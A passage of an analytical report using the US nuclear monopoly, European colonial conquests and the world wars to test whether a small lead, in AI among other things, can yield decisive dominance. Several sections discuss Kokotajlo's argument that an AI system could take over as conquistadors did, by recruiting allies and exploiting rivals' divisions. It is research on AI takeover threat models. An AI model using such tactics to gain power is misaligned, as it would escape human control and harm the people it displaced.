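Paul Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage but a two-year lead would not, and he asked readers online to correct him. Several thought the American lead had not been decisive, because the United States had fewer than 100 bombs for most of the period and slow aircraft to carry them. One participant replied that these limits existed because the United States had decided not to exploit its lead. He argued that if it had kept its factories and air force on a wartime footing after 1945, about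 a dozen well-maintained bombs dropped on capitals and centres of war production would have been enough.

Good evidence supports the first half of this reply. General Kenneth Nichols, who took charge of the military's atomic weapons programme in 1948, blamed the slow growth of the stockpile partly on a lack of urgency and a reluctance to stockpile obsolete bombs. Truman limited the 1950 military budget to about $15 billion, when the services had asked for $29 billion. But greater urgency could not have removed every obstacle. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first mass-produced bomb did not enter production until March 1949.

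The claim that a dozen bombs would have been enough is much weaker. Harmon's committee considered an attack ten times as large, assumed that it went perfectly and still did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. The Joint Chiefs cautioned that the committee's views on morale were only informed opinions. Even so, nobody had better evidence that destroying a few cities would have made Stalin give in.

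Secrecy makes it harder to argue that the United States held back because it knew it had too few bombs, since some senior officials did not know how many it had. The Army chief of staff did not brief Truman on the stockpile until September 1946. James Forrestal, the Navy secretary who later became the first secretary of defense, admitted that he did not know its size. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reports that Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing atomic energy, was still asking in 1949 whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

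### The advocates of preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the lead before it disappeared. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the military, thought war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union was inevitable and favoured striking first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes similar views among senior officers. In April 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued in a classified memo for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson taught at the Air War College that destroying an enemy's air power before it could attack was a form of defence.

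The idea reached the president through a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. In its final report, in December 1947, the board said that the United States should revise its traditional view of what counts as aggression and be ready to attack before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. He did not adopt the policy, and in his memoirs he wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace".

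Advocates of preventive war became most outspoken after the monopoly had ended. Anderson recommended such a war in a 1950 interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for a willingness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The advocates were a small minority, and most Americans disliked the idea of striking first.

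Truman objected to starting a war, but he was willing to use the bomb in one if necessary. He had already used it twice, and in September 1948 he approved a policy that the country must be ready to use it in a war. He told Forrestal that he prayed he would never have to decide to use it again, but that he would if necessary.

Events after 1949 give the best evidence of whether restraint or inability kept the United States from using the bomb. According to CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, the United States had 369 bombs at the end of 1950 and the Soviet Union had 5. By the end of 1953, they had 1,436 and 120. The United States could now carry out attacks far larger than Trojan, and for most of this time it was at war with China, which had no nuclear weapons. Yet it did not use the bomb against the Soviet Union or China. A shortage of bombs cannot explain this, so the United States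 must have shown restraint, though probably partly because it feared losing Western Europe.

Before 1949, the United States lacked the means to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, partly because its leaders had not set out to exploit the monopoly. By the time it had the means, they still did not want to start a war. A more ruthless government might have built more bombs sooner, but it would have had to fight a third world war to find out whether they were enough.

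The United States would then have had to keep every other country from building a bomb. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one reader thought it might have stopped the Soviet Union but not Britain, China and India later. Another pointed out that in 1968 the CIA still thought Israel might begin a nuclear weapons programme in the next few years, although Israel had already built a bomb.

### How much of the four-year lead was usable

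An estimated 44 months of the 49-month American monopoly passed before the United States had enough bombs for Trojan, a war plan that its own experts did not expect to win the war. Trojan called for 133 bombs. The stockpile grew from 110 at the end of 1948 to 170 in the middle of 1949, so it probably passed 133 around March 1949. The number of suitable bombers had passed 120 that January. The Soviet test ended the monopoly in August.

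The Soviet test did not end the American advantage at once. At the end of 1950, the Soviet Union had five bombs and the United States had 369. An American government willing to attack might have had another year or two to do it. But a lead has to last long enough for a country to produce the weapon in quantity, get it to the target and use it, and the country has to be willing to use it.

One participant in the discussion thought the delay in production made nuclear weapons a poor analogy for AI, because a developer can copy finished software almost immediately. That could remove much of the 44 months, provided the developer already had enough computers to run the copies. Faster copying would not make the developer's government more willing to attack or its rival more willing to surrender.

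## Conquests by economically smaller powers

Between 1945 and 1949, the United States had the best weapon and the largest economy but couldn't control the Soviet Union. Several European expeditions between 1500 and 1850 gained control over other countries with a small fraction of their opponents' people and money. These conquests are the best historical evidence that dominance doesn't require the larger economy. The evidence is weaker in some cases, because the country behind the expedition was as rich as the one it attacked.

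### How large the economies were

Most comparisons start from the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, who multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per head in *The World Economy* (2001). The results are rough, and Maddison warned in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) that before 1820 "the documentation is weaker and the element of conjecture bigger". The table gives the size of the conqueror's economy as a percentage of its opponent's, with a range in brackets.

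| Conqueror and opponent | Population | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and Mexico, 1500 | 91% (27–151%) | 150% (45–250%) |
| Spain and Peru, 1500 | 170% (76–340%) | 290% (130–580%) |
| Portugal and India, 1500 | 0.9% (0.9–1.3%) | 1.0% (1.0–1.5%) |
| Britain and India, 1700 | 5% (4–5%) | 12% (7–16%) |
| Britain and China, 1840 | 7% (6–9%) | 25% (16–53%) |

The ranges for 1500 reflect only differences between population estimates, which for Mexico run from 4.5 million to 25 million. The figures also use modern borders, although the Aztecs ruled only part of today's Mexico and the Inca empire extended far beyond Peru. The 1840 figures are interpolated between Maddison's estimates for 1820 and 1870.

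The GDP range for India in 1700 also implies that Indian income per head was between a third and three-fifths of Britain's. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, estimate that Indian income per head fell from over 60 per cent of the British level in 1600 to under 15 per cent in 1871. An earlier version, Broadberry and Gupta's *Indian GDP, 1600-1871* (2010), put it at more than 80 per cent as late as 1650. Such a large revision within five years is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

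Spain probably had a larger economy than either Mexico or Peru. By Maddison's central estimates, it produced about one and a half times as much as Mexico and nearly three times as much as Peru, though the Spanish crown committed almost none of this output to either conquest. These conquests therefore show that a tiny force can conquer a large state, while the examples of a smaller economy conquering a larger one are Portugal and Britain in Asia.

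Total output exaggerates how far Britain trailed India and China, because people must eat before a ruler can tax them. Broadberry and Gupta put bare subsistence at $400 a year in 1990 prices. Subtracting $400 per person from Maddison's figures leaves Britain in 1700 with about 29 per cent of India's surplus, compared with 12 per cent of its total output. In 1840 Britain had more than half of China's surplus. Britain also had the kind of economy that could finance fleets. Mäkelä (2026) quotes Bishnupriya Gupta on its large sector "specialising in trade, banking and insurance and manufacturing".

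### Cortés and his allies

Kokotajlo (2020) used three of these conquests to argue that an AI system could take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. The first was by Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He had no permission for a conquest, and the Spanish governor of Cuba later sent a larger force to arrest him.

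On the way to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others. His most important allies were the Tlaxcalans, who had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. He entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. When the governor's force arrived, Cortés marched to the coast, defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. But the people of Tenochtitlan rebelled, Moctezuma died, and in the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fled the city with heavy losses.

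They recovered in Tlaxcala and returned the next year. Kokotajlo estimates that about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors made the final attack, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. So the two armies were similar in size, and about one soldier in 100 on Cortés's side was Spanish. One could just as accurately say that a coalition of Mexican cities overthrew the Aztecs with Spanish help. The Spaniards then broke their treaties with many of these allies and took control of the whole region.

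In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. A would-be ruler offers them a better "Schelling point" than his rivals, meaning a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle. If each success had doubled Cortés's following, eight successes would have taken him from 500 men to 128,000. If he had lost more men than he gained each time, his force would have shrunk, however good its weapons were. A small advantage can therefore have a very large effect if it lets a conqueror gain more men than he loses with each success, but only where many people already want the current ruler gone.

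### Pizarro and the captured emperor

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war and had an army camped nearby. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, killed his attendants in an ambush and took him prisoner. The army withdrew, and for months Atahualpa issued orders on the Spaniards' behalf. His subjects delivered about six tons of gold and twelve of silver as a ransom, but Pizarro had him killed.

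This worked because the Inca state concentrated so much authority in one man. The Aztec state depended less on its ruler, and Cortés's control through Moctezuma collapsed within eight months.

Pizarro still needed allies to take the capital, Cuzco, and he found them among Inca generals and subject peoples. He then ruled through a new emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped in 1536 and rebelled. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The conquest lasted until the final Inca stronghold fell in 1572, forty years after Pizarro had captured the emperor Atahualpa in an afternoon.

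### Albuquerque and the ports

In 1506, when Portugal had about a million people, Afonso de Albuquerque helped its king plan how to seize the Indian Ocean's trade. He wanted the ports that ships had to pass or stop at, so that Portugal could tax other merchants or shut them out. He did not try to conquer the large states around the ocean. With about a thousand European soldiers at a time, he took Goa on the Indian coast in 1510 and Malacca, which controlled the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, in 1511. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515.

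The Portuguese faced opponents who had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannon than they did. But the Portuguese had better ships and more experience of fighting from them. They also had local help, and used local troops to garrison what they took. Their fleet could attack one port at full strength, while the defenders had to guard many.

Albuquerque attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513 and failed to take it, so Kokotajlo is wrong that he had completed the plan by that year. Portugal never closed the Red Sea route, and by mid-century large quantities of Asian spices were again reaching the Mediterranean through it.

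### Clive and the taxes of Bengal

The English East India Company was a trading business with its own small army. In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured its settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the town and then joined a plot to replace the nawab. The other conspirators included Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, and the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal.

In June 1757 about 3,000 East India Company troops, two-thirds of them Indian, met a Bengali army of some 50,000 at Plassey. Mir Jafar kept his part of that army out of the fighting, and the rest fled. He became nawab and paid the Company about £2.5 million and Clive personally £234,000.

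The Company gained more eight years later, when the Mughal emperor, whom it had beaten along with his allies at Buxar in 1764, granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected a net gain of about £1.65 million a year. The Company used such revenue to hire Indian soldiers and conquer more of India, and by 1805 it had an army of more than 150,000.

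The conquered supplied many of the resources for conquest in the Spanish cases too. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring peoples as soon as the Aztecs had fallen. The Spaniards kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour and worked through local nobles, so they could collect revenue without first building a government. A commenter under Kokotajlo's talk notes that the Spanish government spent little on America, while enough silver flowed from America to Europe to cause inflation there.

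These gains also make the later wars weaker examples of a smaller economy defeating a larger one. When Britain attacked China in 1839, its economy was about a quarter the size of China's, or roughly three-quarters with India included. Many of the soldiers Britain sent were Indian, and the opium trade it was fighting to protect depended on a crop from India.

The conquerors could start with a smaller economy, but they soon had to seize a larger one. An empire's land, mines and taxpayers can change hands almost intact. But a state that used AI to disable a rival's government would gain much less if the rival's factories stopped working or its engineers refused to help.

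### Technology and experience

Kokotajlo thinks technology is only part of the explanation. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico.

He suggests the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Their opponents had never dealt with such people and misjudged what they would dare to do. Such experience costs little and would not appear in any measure of economic output.

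The argument is plausible for Pizarro's ambush, which copied a trick that had worked in Mexico, but it is hard to test because the main evidence that the conquistadors were more cunning is that they won. For the Tlaxcalans, using a band of well-armed foreigners to destroy their worst enemy was good strategy, even if it later turned out to be a mistake.

Kokotajlo also plays down the gap in equipment. OECD's *The World Economy* describes the Americas at the time of the conquest as having no draught animals, wheeled vehicles or metal weapons. This overstates the lack of metal weapons, since Inca soldiers carried bronze-headed maces, but no army in Mexico or Peru had steel or had ever faced cavalry. The conquerors' technological lead was wide in the Americas, much wider than in Asia.

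### The objection from disease

Matthew Barnett objected that European diseases, above all smallpox, were the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. An epidemic probably killed Atahualpa's father and the father's chosen heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, smallpox spread while Cortés was preparing his return to Tenochtitlan, and it killed Moctezuma's successor. Barnett added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Diseases there hindered the Europeans, and quinine, a treatment for malaria, later helped them survive.

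Kokotajlo replied that a small force's victory would be astonishing even if disease had first killed 90 per cent of a society 10,000 times its size, because the survivors would still outnumber the force 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine in ten people may keep far less than a tenth of its power, because the survivors also lose their commanders, their harvests and their ability to act together.

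A death rate of 90 per cent is too high for the years of the conquest itself. Maddison thought that Mexico lost two-thirds of its people over the whole sixteenth century. He rejected estimates of a 95 per cent fall, partly because they imply that central Mexico did not regain its old population until 1970, whereas Europe recovered from the Black Death within a century. Even the historians who defend the higher figure spread the deaths over more than eighty years. Kokotajlo compares the losses during the conquest to those in the Black Death, after which no small band of foreigners took over a European kingdom.

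The timing of the smallpox epidemic in Mexico also favours Kokotajlo's argument. The disease seems to have arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after he had allied with Tlaxcala and captured Moctezuma, and it then killed people on both sides. Peru is a much better case for Barnett, because the epidemic there came before the conquest and divided the empire.

Kokotajlo also replies that disease did not help Albuquerque. This is true, but Albuquerque took ports, so his success doesn't show that a small force could have conquered an inland empire without an epidemic. Plassey is a better answer to the disease objection, because Bengal was a populous inland state whose people had no special vulnerability to European diseases. Many newly arrived Europeans died of disease there.

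Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three histories of the conquests. He should have kept it, because Cortés found subjects and neighbours who hated the Aztecs, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, and Clive found a court full of conspirators. Such divisions are common enough that the caveat weakens his argument only slightly, but a conqueror who meets a united opponent cannot create them at will.

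### How superior were European forces?

The economic historian Philip Hoffman gives technology a larger role in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He argues that centuries of war between European rulers gave Europe a lead in gunpowder technology, in which he includes the ships, forts, training and organisation needed to use guns well.

His model treats war as a contest between two rulers for a prize worth *P*. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to take part and a further cost for each unit of military effort, *c*<sub>1</sub> for the ruler who can raise forces more cheaply and *c*<sub>2</sub> for the other. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. The weaker ruler then joins the contest only if

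$$P \ge b\left(1 + \frac{c_2}{c_1}\right)^2$$

and the two together make an effort of *P*/(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>). Rulers with equal costs will fight when the prize is at least 4 times the fixed cost. If one ruler's costs are three times the other's, the prize has to be at least 16 times the fixed cost. Armies improve their weapons by using them, so progress is fastest where well-matched rulers fight often over large prizes and spend heavily on new weapons. Europe had many such rulers. China was usually much stronger than its neighbours, and early guns were of little use against its most dangerous enemies, the mounted nomads to its north.

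If Hoffman is right, Cortés's weapons were cheap only for him, because European taxpayers had been paying to develop them for generations. American taxpayers had similarly paid for the dams and aircraft that the Manhattan Project later used.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that Europeans had much of a military lead outside the Americas before the nineteenth century. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he points out that the forces they sent overseas were tiny and unlike the large armies that fought in Europe. Europeans survived in Asia by deferring to powerful rulers, finding local partners and concentrating on the sea, which often mattered little to rulers who lived off land taxes.

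The East India Company's history supports Sharman. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb and lost so badly that it had to beg his pardon and pay a fine. In 1757 it won at Plassey. Britain's economy had grown somewhat relative to India's, but far too little to explain the different outcome. A bigger change was that the Mughal empire had broken up after Aurangzeb's death in 1707, so the Company now faced a single province. Bengal and its neighbours had perhaps 30 million people. Maddison's figure for Indian income implies that their economy was about the same size as Britain's.

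Hoffman's view, unlike Sharman's, explains a battle near Madras in 1746, in which about a thousand French-led soldiers, most of them Indian, defeated an Indian army roughly ten times as large. They won through drill and rapid volleys, which European armies had developed in wars against one another. So by the 1750s Europeans did have a lead in land warfare in India, but it was a lead in training, which Indian rulers could hire officers to copy. Several soon did, but by then the Company had Bengal's revenue and could outspend them.

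### Failed expeditions and Japan

Kokotajlo considers whether he picked unusual cases. He argues that three enormous successes within thirty years by people from one small region can hardly be luck, and that the conquistadors had few failures because the Americas had no other empires to attack. When someone asked him about failed conquistadors, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around and starved.

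There were more serious failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them came back. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and kept the Spaniards out of most of their land for more than two centuries. In 1578 the king of Portugal invaded Morocco with an army many times the size of any that Albuquerque had led. The Moroccans destroyed it and killed him, and two years later Portugal came under the Spanish crown. Kokotajlo found Albuquerque by looking for another success, so his three cases show that such conquests are possible but provide little evidence of how often they work.

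Small powers outside Europe also conquered economically larger ones, without the advantages Europeans had. The Manchus, a people of perhaps a million or fewer, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled China until 1912. They relied on Chinese generals who changed sides and on the existing Chinese civil service.

Japan shows that a weaker state can avoid conquest if it has time. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and Western governments soon imposed unequal treaties. Kokotajlo argues that Japan survived despite its severe technological disadvantage because it had no disadvantage in diplomatic experience. Japanese officials had read about China's defeat in 1842 and had studied Western science through Dutch traders for generations. They could also play several Western powers against one another.

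Adapting was still difficult for Japan. The government that had received the Americans fell in 1868, and its successors introduced conscription and built modern arsenals, shipyards and schools. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. The Incas were also learning, as Manco's victories in the mountains show, but by 1536 the Spaniards already held the capital and had Inca allies. Japan, by contrast, began its main reforms fifteen years after the Americans arrived, and no one occupied the country in that time. A leader that wants to prevent such a recovery has to act before its rival learns how the lead works.

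### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo also uses the European empires to support his argument that power can change hands before growth accelerates. By 1700, he writes, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output growth did not clearly speed up until around 1850. He thinks by 1700 non-Western societies could do little to change the outcome.

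European powers dominated the oceans by 1700, but their control on land was still limited. The Dutch held ports and some islands in the East Indies and left local rulers in charge of most of the region. By Maddison's figures, all of Latin America had 12 million people in 1700, or 2 per cent of the world's population. By a common estimate, Europeans and their descendants controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914, so they gained more than half of that land after 1800.

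The British conquest of India is a better example for Kokotajlo's argument than any conquest before 1700. India had about a fifth of the world's people in 1820, and the East India Company had become the dominant power there by 1818. World output had hardly accelerated by then, and Britain's own growth was still slow by later standards, so someone watching world GDP would have missed the conquest.

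The later conquests depended much more on industry. In the war of 1839 to 1842, British steamers towed warships up Chinese rivers and attacked forts that sailing ships could not easily have reached. Quinine, steamboats and rapid-firing guns opened the interior of Africa to European conquest after 1870. By then, Europe's growth was obvious. The European record therefore supports Kokotajlo's order of events for the Americas, the seas and India, but contradicts it for most of Africa and for the attacks on China.

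### Coasts, interiors and how long control lasted

| Place | What the conquerors held | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | The interior | 1521 | 1821 |
| Peru | The interior, with Inca resistance to 1572 | 1533 | 1824 |
| Goa | A port and some land around it | 1510 | 1961 |
| Malacca | A port | 1511 | 1641 |
| Hormuz | A port | 1515 | 1622 |
| Bengal | The interior, with tax rights from 1765 | 1757 | 1947 |
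| China | Hong Kong and privileges in treaty ports | 1842 | 1943 (Hong Kong 1997) |

A power with better ships could take a port in days and supply it by sea. But the port gave it no control over the people inland, and anyone with a stronger fleet could take the port away. After leading at sea for roughly a century, Portugal lost Hormuz to the English and Persians, and Malacca to the Dutch, who had help from the neighbouring sultanate of Johor. The Netherlands was also a small country, with only about 1.5 million people in 1600, but it was richer than Portugal.

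The treaty of 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong, access to five Chinese ports and 21 million silver dollars. That was a great deal to extract from an economy four times the size of Britain's, but Britain never tried to rule China's interior.

Ruling the interior took longer and required the cooperation of local people, but it gave the conquerors taxpayers and soldiers, which is probably why Spain and Britain kept their inland empires for so long. Disease may have mattered more at this stage than during the fighting. Kokotajlo suggests it may have helped the Spaniards dominate their former allies, and Mexico's population was still falling decades after Tenochtitlan fell.

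The conquerors' descendants sometimes kept their position after the conquering country had lost control. At the end of Spanish rule, according to figures Maddison reports, Mexico had 6.8 million people. About 70,000 had come from Spain, and 1.2 million were locally born whites of Spanish descent. Those who took power at independence in 1821 came largely from this second group.

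## Economic size and quality of forces in the world wars

The two world wars are the best evidence that lasting dominance requires a large economy. Unlike the wars in Mexico or Bengal, they were fought between industrial states, and the coalition with the larger economy won both. In both wars, however, the attackers planned to win before production could matter, and in 1940 Germany defeated France this way in six weeks.

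### The balance between the coalitions

The economic historian Mark Harrison totalled the population and output of each side in *The economics of World War II* (1998), and Broadberry and Harrison did the same for the earlier war in *The Economics of World War I* (2005). The table shows the Allied total divided by the total for Germany and its partners. It uses output from the last full year of peace, 1913 or 1938, so the ratios change only when countries join, leave or change hands.

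| Date and coverage | Population | GDP | GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914, with colonies and minor allies | 5.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 1914, great powers only | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1918, with colonies and minor allies | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 1918, great powers only | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1938, with colonies and minor allies | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1938, great powers only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1942, with colonies and minor allies, without China | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
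| 1942, great powers only | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The rows for great powers are the better guide, because colonies added little strength. In 1913, Britain's colonies had eight times its population and about the same total output, but their people needed most of that output to survive.

Output also changed during the wars. By 1918 British and American output had grown by more than a tenth, while German output had fallen by 18 per cent and Austrian by 27 per cent. Allowing for these changes raises the great-power ratio for 1918 from 2.5 to about 3.4, assuming Hungary's output fell as steeply as Austria's. In the Second World War, American output nearly doubled. In Harrison's corrected figures, the Allied advantage was 2.0 in 1941, 3.1 in 1944 and 5.0 in 1945. The 1945 figure is so high partly because the German and Japanese economies were collapsing in defeat.

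The ratio of 2.0 includes the Soviet Union and the United States for all of 1941, although the Soviet Union entered the war only in June and the United States in December. That spring, Britain's home economy was less than half the size of the German, Austrian, Italian and occupied French economies combined. Germany brought overwhelming economic odds on itself later that year by invading the Soviet Union and declaring war on the United States.

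### Why income per head mattered

Broadberry and Harrison explain why peasant countries ran short of food in the First World War while Britain did not starve. Many observers before 1914 had expected the reverse, thinking that a peasant country would have an advantage in a long war because it could feed itself. But in peasant countries the army took young men and horses from the farms, and factories switched to weapons. Peasants could no longer buy the cloth and tools for which they normally sold their grain, so they kept it. Food prices soared in the towns. Governments then tried to buy food at low fixed prices, which gave farmers even less reason to sell.

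Russia's cities therefore went hungry while the country as a whole still had enough food. The same happened in Austria-Hungary and in Germany, which had advanced heavy industry but still employed much of its workforce on unproductive farms. Britain and the United States offered farmers higher prices and got more food.

Richer countries also mobilized a larger share of their men. Broadberry and Harrison found that, across 18 countries and the French colonies in the First World War, each extra $1,000 of income per head, in 1990 prices, went with a rise of more than 7 percentage points in the share of men aged 15 to 49 who served, after allowing for distance from the front and time spent at war. In *Why the Rich Won* (2004), Harrison found that prewar income per head accounted for three-fifths of the variation in how much countries' output changed across both wars.

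These results come from small samples with awkward exceptions. Harrison left Italy out of the production figures for the First World War because its official statistics imply an extraordinary boom that no historian has recorded. The Soviet Union was poor but moved 44 per cent of its national product from civilian to military use in two years, faster than any other great power. Harrison's analysis includes a separate variable for the Soviet command economy, but this does not explain why the country was an exception.

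Conquerors could also take more from countries with higher income per head. Germany extracted 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the farming regions of the east. Occupied France supplied as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union. But France's output fell by more than half between 1939 and 1944, so Germany was taking a share of a shrinking economy.

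### Winning before production counts

Both wars began with an attempt to win before production could decide the outcome. In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France in six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. Its army came close but stopped at the Marne, and economic size began to matter only after that.

Germany tried again in March 1918, when its troops used a better method of attack to break through the Allied lines and advance dozens of kilometres. But Germany could no longer supply its army. The troops were underfed and badly clothed, and many stopped attacking to eat and drink what they found in the Allied trenches. The Allies had enough equipment to regroup and counterattack.

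The campaign of 1940 is much better evidence that a narrow lead can bring dominance. Together, the British and French home economies were about a fifth larger than Germany's, and the French army had more tanks. Germany concentrated its tanks, gave them radios and sent them through the Ardennes, where the French did not expect a major attack. France asked for an armistice within six weeks. Germany gained control of a great power and held it for four years.

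Germany's success reflected higher military spending as well as skill. In 1939 it spent 23 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, while Britain spent 15 per cent of a smaller income, so Germany spent about twice as much. It had mobilised earlier, and a quick victory would let it use that head start before its opponents caught up.

The same method failed against Britain and the Soviet Union. Harrison argues that it failed because the Allies were more willing to resist than Germany and Japan had expected and could delay defeat long enough to mobilise. Geography helped, since German tanks could not cross the Channel and the Soviet Union could lose a territory larger than France and keep fighting. Harrison attributes the end of the Axis advance mainly to military failures and argues that economic weakness became decisive only afterwards.

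In *Why the Rich Won*, Harrison accepts that economic size would have mattered little if the attackers' plans had worked, which supports part of the argument that a narrow lead in AI could bring dominance. Economic size decided the world wars because the governments that were losing in the first months, except France's, did not give up.

### Tanks, jets and missiles

Once the quick victories stopped, Germany and Japan tried to make up for smaller numbers with better soldiers and weapons. A simple model by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester gives an idea of how much better they had to be. Suppose two forces of *A* and *B* units shoot at each other, and each unit destroys enemy units at a rate of *a* or *b*. Then

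$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

and the two sides are evenly matched when *aA*² = *bB*². Numbers count twice, because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it receives over more units. A side that is outnumbered two to one needs units that are four times as effective.

From 1942 to 1944 the Allies built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and 4.7 times as many tanks. Under Lanchester's rule, which squares the numerical advantage, Axis aircraft would have had to be about 7 times as effective as Allied aircraft to make up the difference, and Axis tanks about 22 times as effective as Allied tanks. The rule assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy, which is rarely true, so the real requirement was probably lower. If strength were simply proportional to numbers, Axis aircraft would have had to be 2.6 times as effective and Axis tanks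 4.7 times.

No country had a lead of even that size. Among the main fighters of 1942 and 1943 that Harrison lists, the fastest American one flew at 700 kilometres an hour, the fastest British at 657, the fastest Soviet and German ones at 630 and the fastest Japanese at 605. Leads in particular weapons also disappeared quickly. In 1941 the Germans met Soviet tanks that were better than their own. By 1943 the Germans had better tanks, and Soviet designers had to catch up again.

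The Messerschmitt 262, the first jet fighter to see combat, was a larger advance. It reached about 870 kilometres an hour and entered service in 1944. Germany built about 1,400 of them, while the Allies built 130,000 combat aircraft in 1944 alone. On 18 March 1945, in one of the largest jet attacks of the war, 37 Me 262s met more than 1,200 American bombers and 600 escorts. The jets shot down 13 aircraft and lost three, but they stopped only about 1 per cent of the bombers.

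Germany's jet fighters were supposed to offset its economic weakness, but that weakness also limited how many it could build and fly. Germany lacked the nickel and chromium for heat-resistant engines, so the engines wore out after 10 to 25 hours of flight. By that stage of the war, it was also short of fuel and trained pilots.

Each side also had a monopoly on one weapon. Harrison counts up to 6,000 ballistic missiles, all German, and four atomic bombs, all American. Germany had spent far more on the missiles than on nuclear research, but they did not affect the outcome, so a monopoly on a weapon does not by itself make it decisive.

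### Predicting winners from GDP

In *The power of nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) argues that GDP and military spending exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries because they do not deduct what a state must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. Beckley prefers measures that deduct these costs. The simplest multiplies GDP by GDP per head, the measure Ding applied to Japan. An answer in the online discussion *Why would GDP x GDP per capita be used as a measurement* describes income per head as a very rough proxy for efficiency, because a richer country has more left over after subsistence.

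Beckley tested the measures on wars and disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 2010, and found that net resources predicted the winners more accurately than gross resources. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), income per head was the best single predictor of victory in his earlier study of 381 battles since 1900, while other research had found that the size of budgets, armies and stockpiles predicted victory no better than a coin toss.

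Harrison's and Broadberry's figures allow a small test on the world wars. For coalitions, the table adds up the members' scores.

| First side against second | GDP ratio | GDP × GDP per head | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany against Russia, 1913 output | 0.95 | 2.3 | Germany won in the east |
| Britain and France against Germany and Austria, 1938 output | 1.25 | 1.3 | France fell in six weeks |
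| Japan against China, 1938 output | 0.5 | 1.6 | Japan took much of the east but could not finish the war |
| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1938 output | 0.98 | 2.3 | Germany lost |
| United States against Japan, 1938 output | 4.7 | 12.3 | The United States won |

Beckley's measure fits Germany's first war with Russia and Japan's early success in China better than GDP does. Both measures fail for France. The most interesting failure is the Soviet Union, which defeated Germany even though Germany had the same 2.3 to 1 advantage as it had over Russia in the first war. Germany had other enemies in both wars, and the Soviet Union received American aid. But the Soviet government also kept food moving from the farms to the cities, which the tsar's government had failed to do, and neither measure can account for that.

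The multiplication is also a crude way to allow for poverty. Subtracting $400 per person for bare subsistence from each country's 1913 income, as with India and China earlier, makes Germany only about 1.2 times as strong as Russia by this measure.

Beckley's result reflects the quality of forces as well as their mass. Half of the measure is income per head, which goes together with schooling, better equipment and competent government, and so indicates how good a country's forces are likely to be. A country that suddenly acquired a superior weapon would be stronger than its score, because the score reflects only the average productivity of its whole economy.

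### What military spending misses

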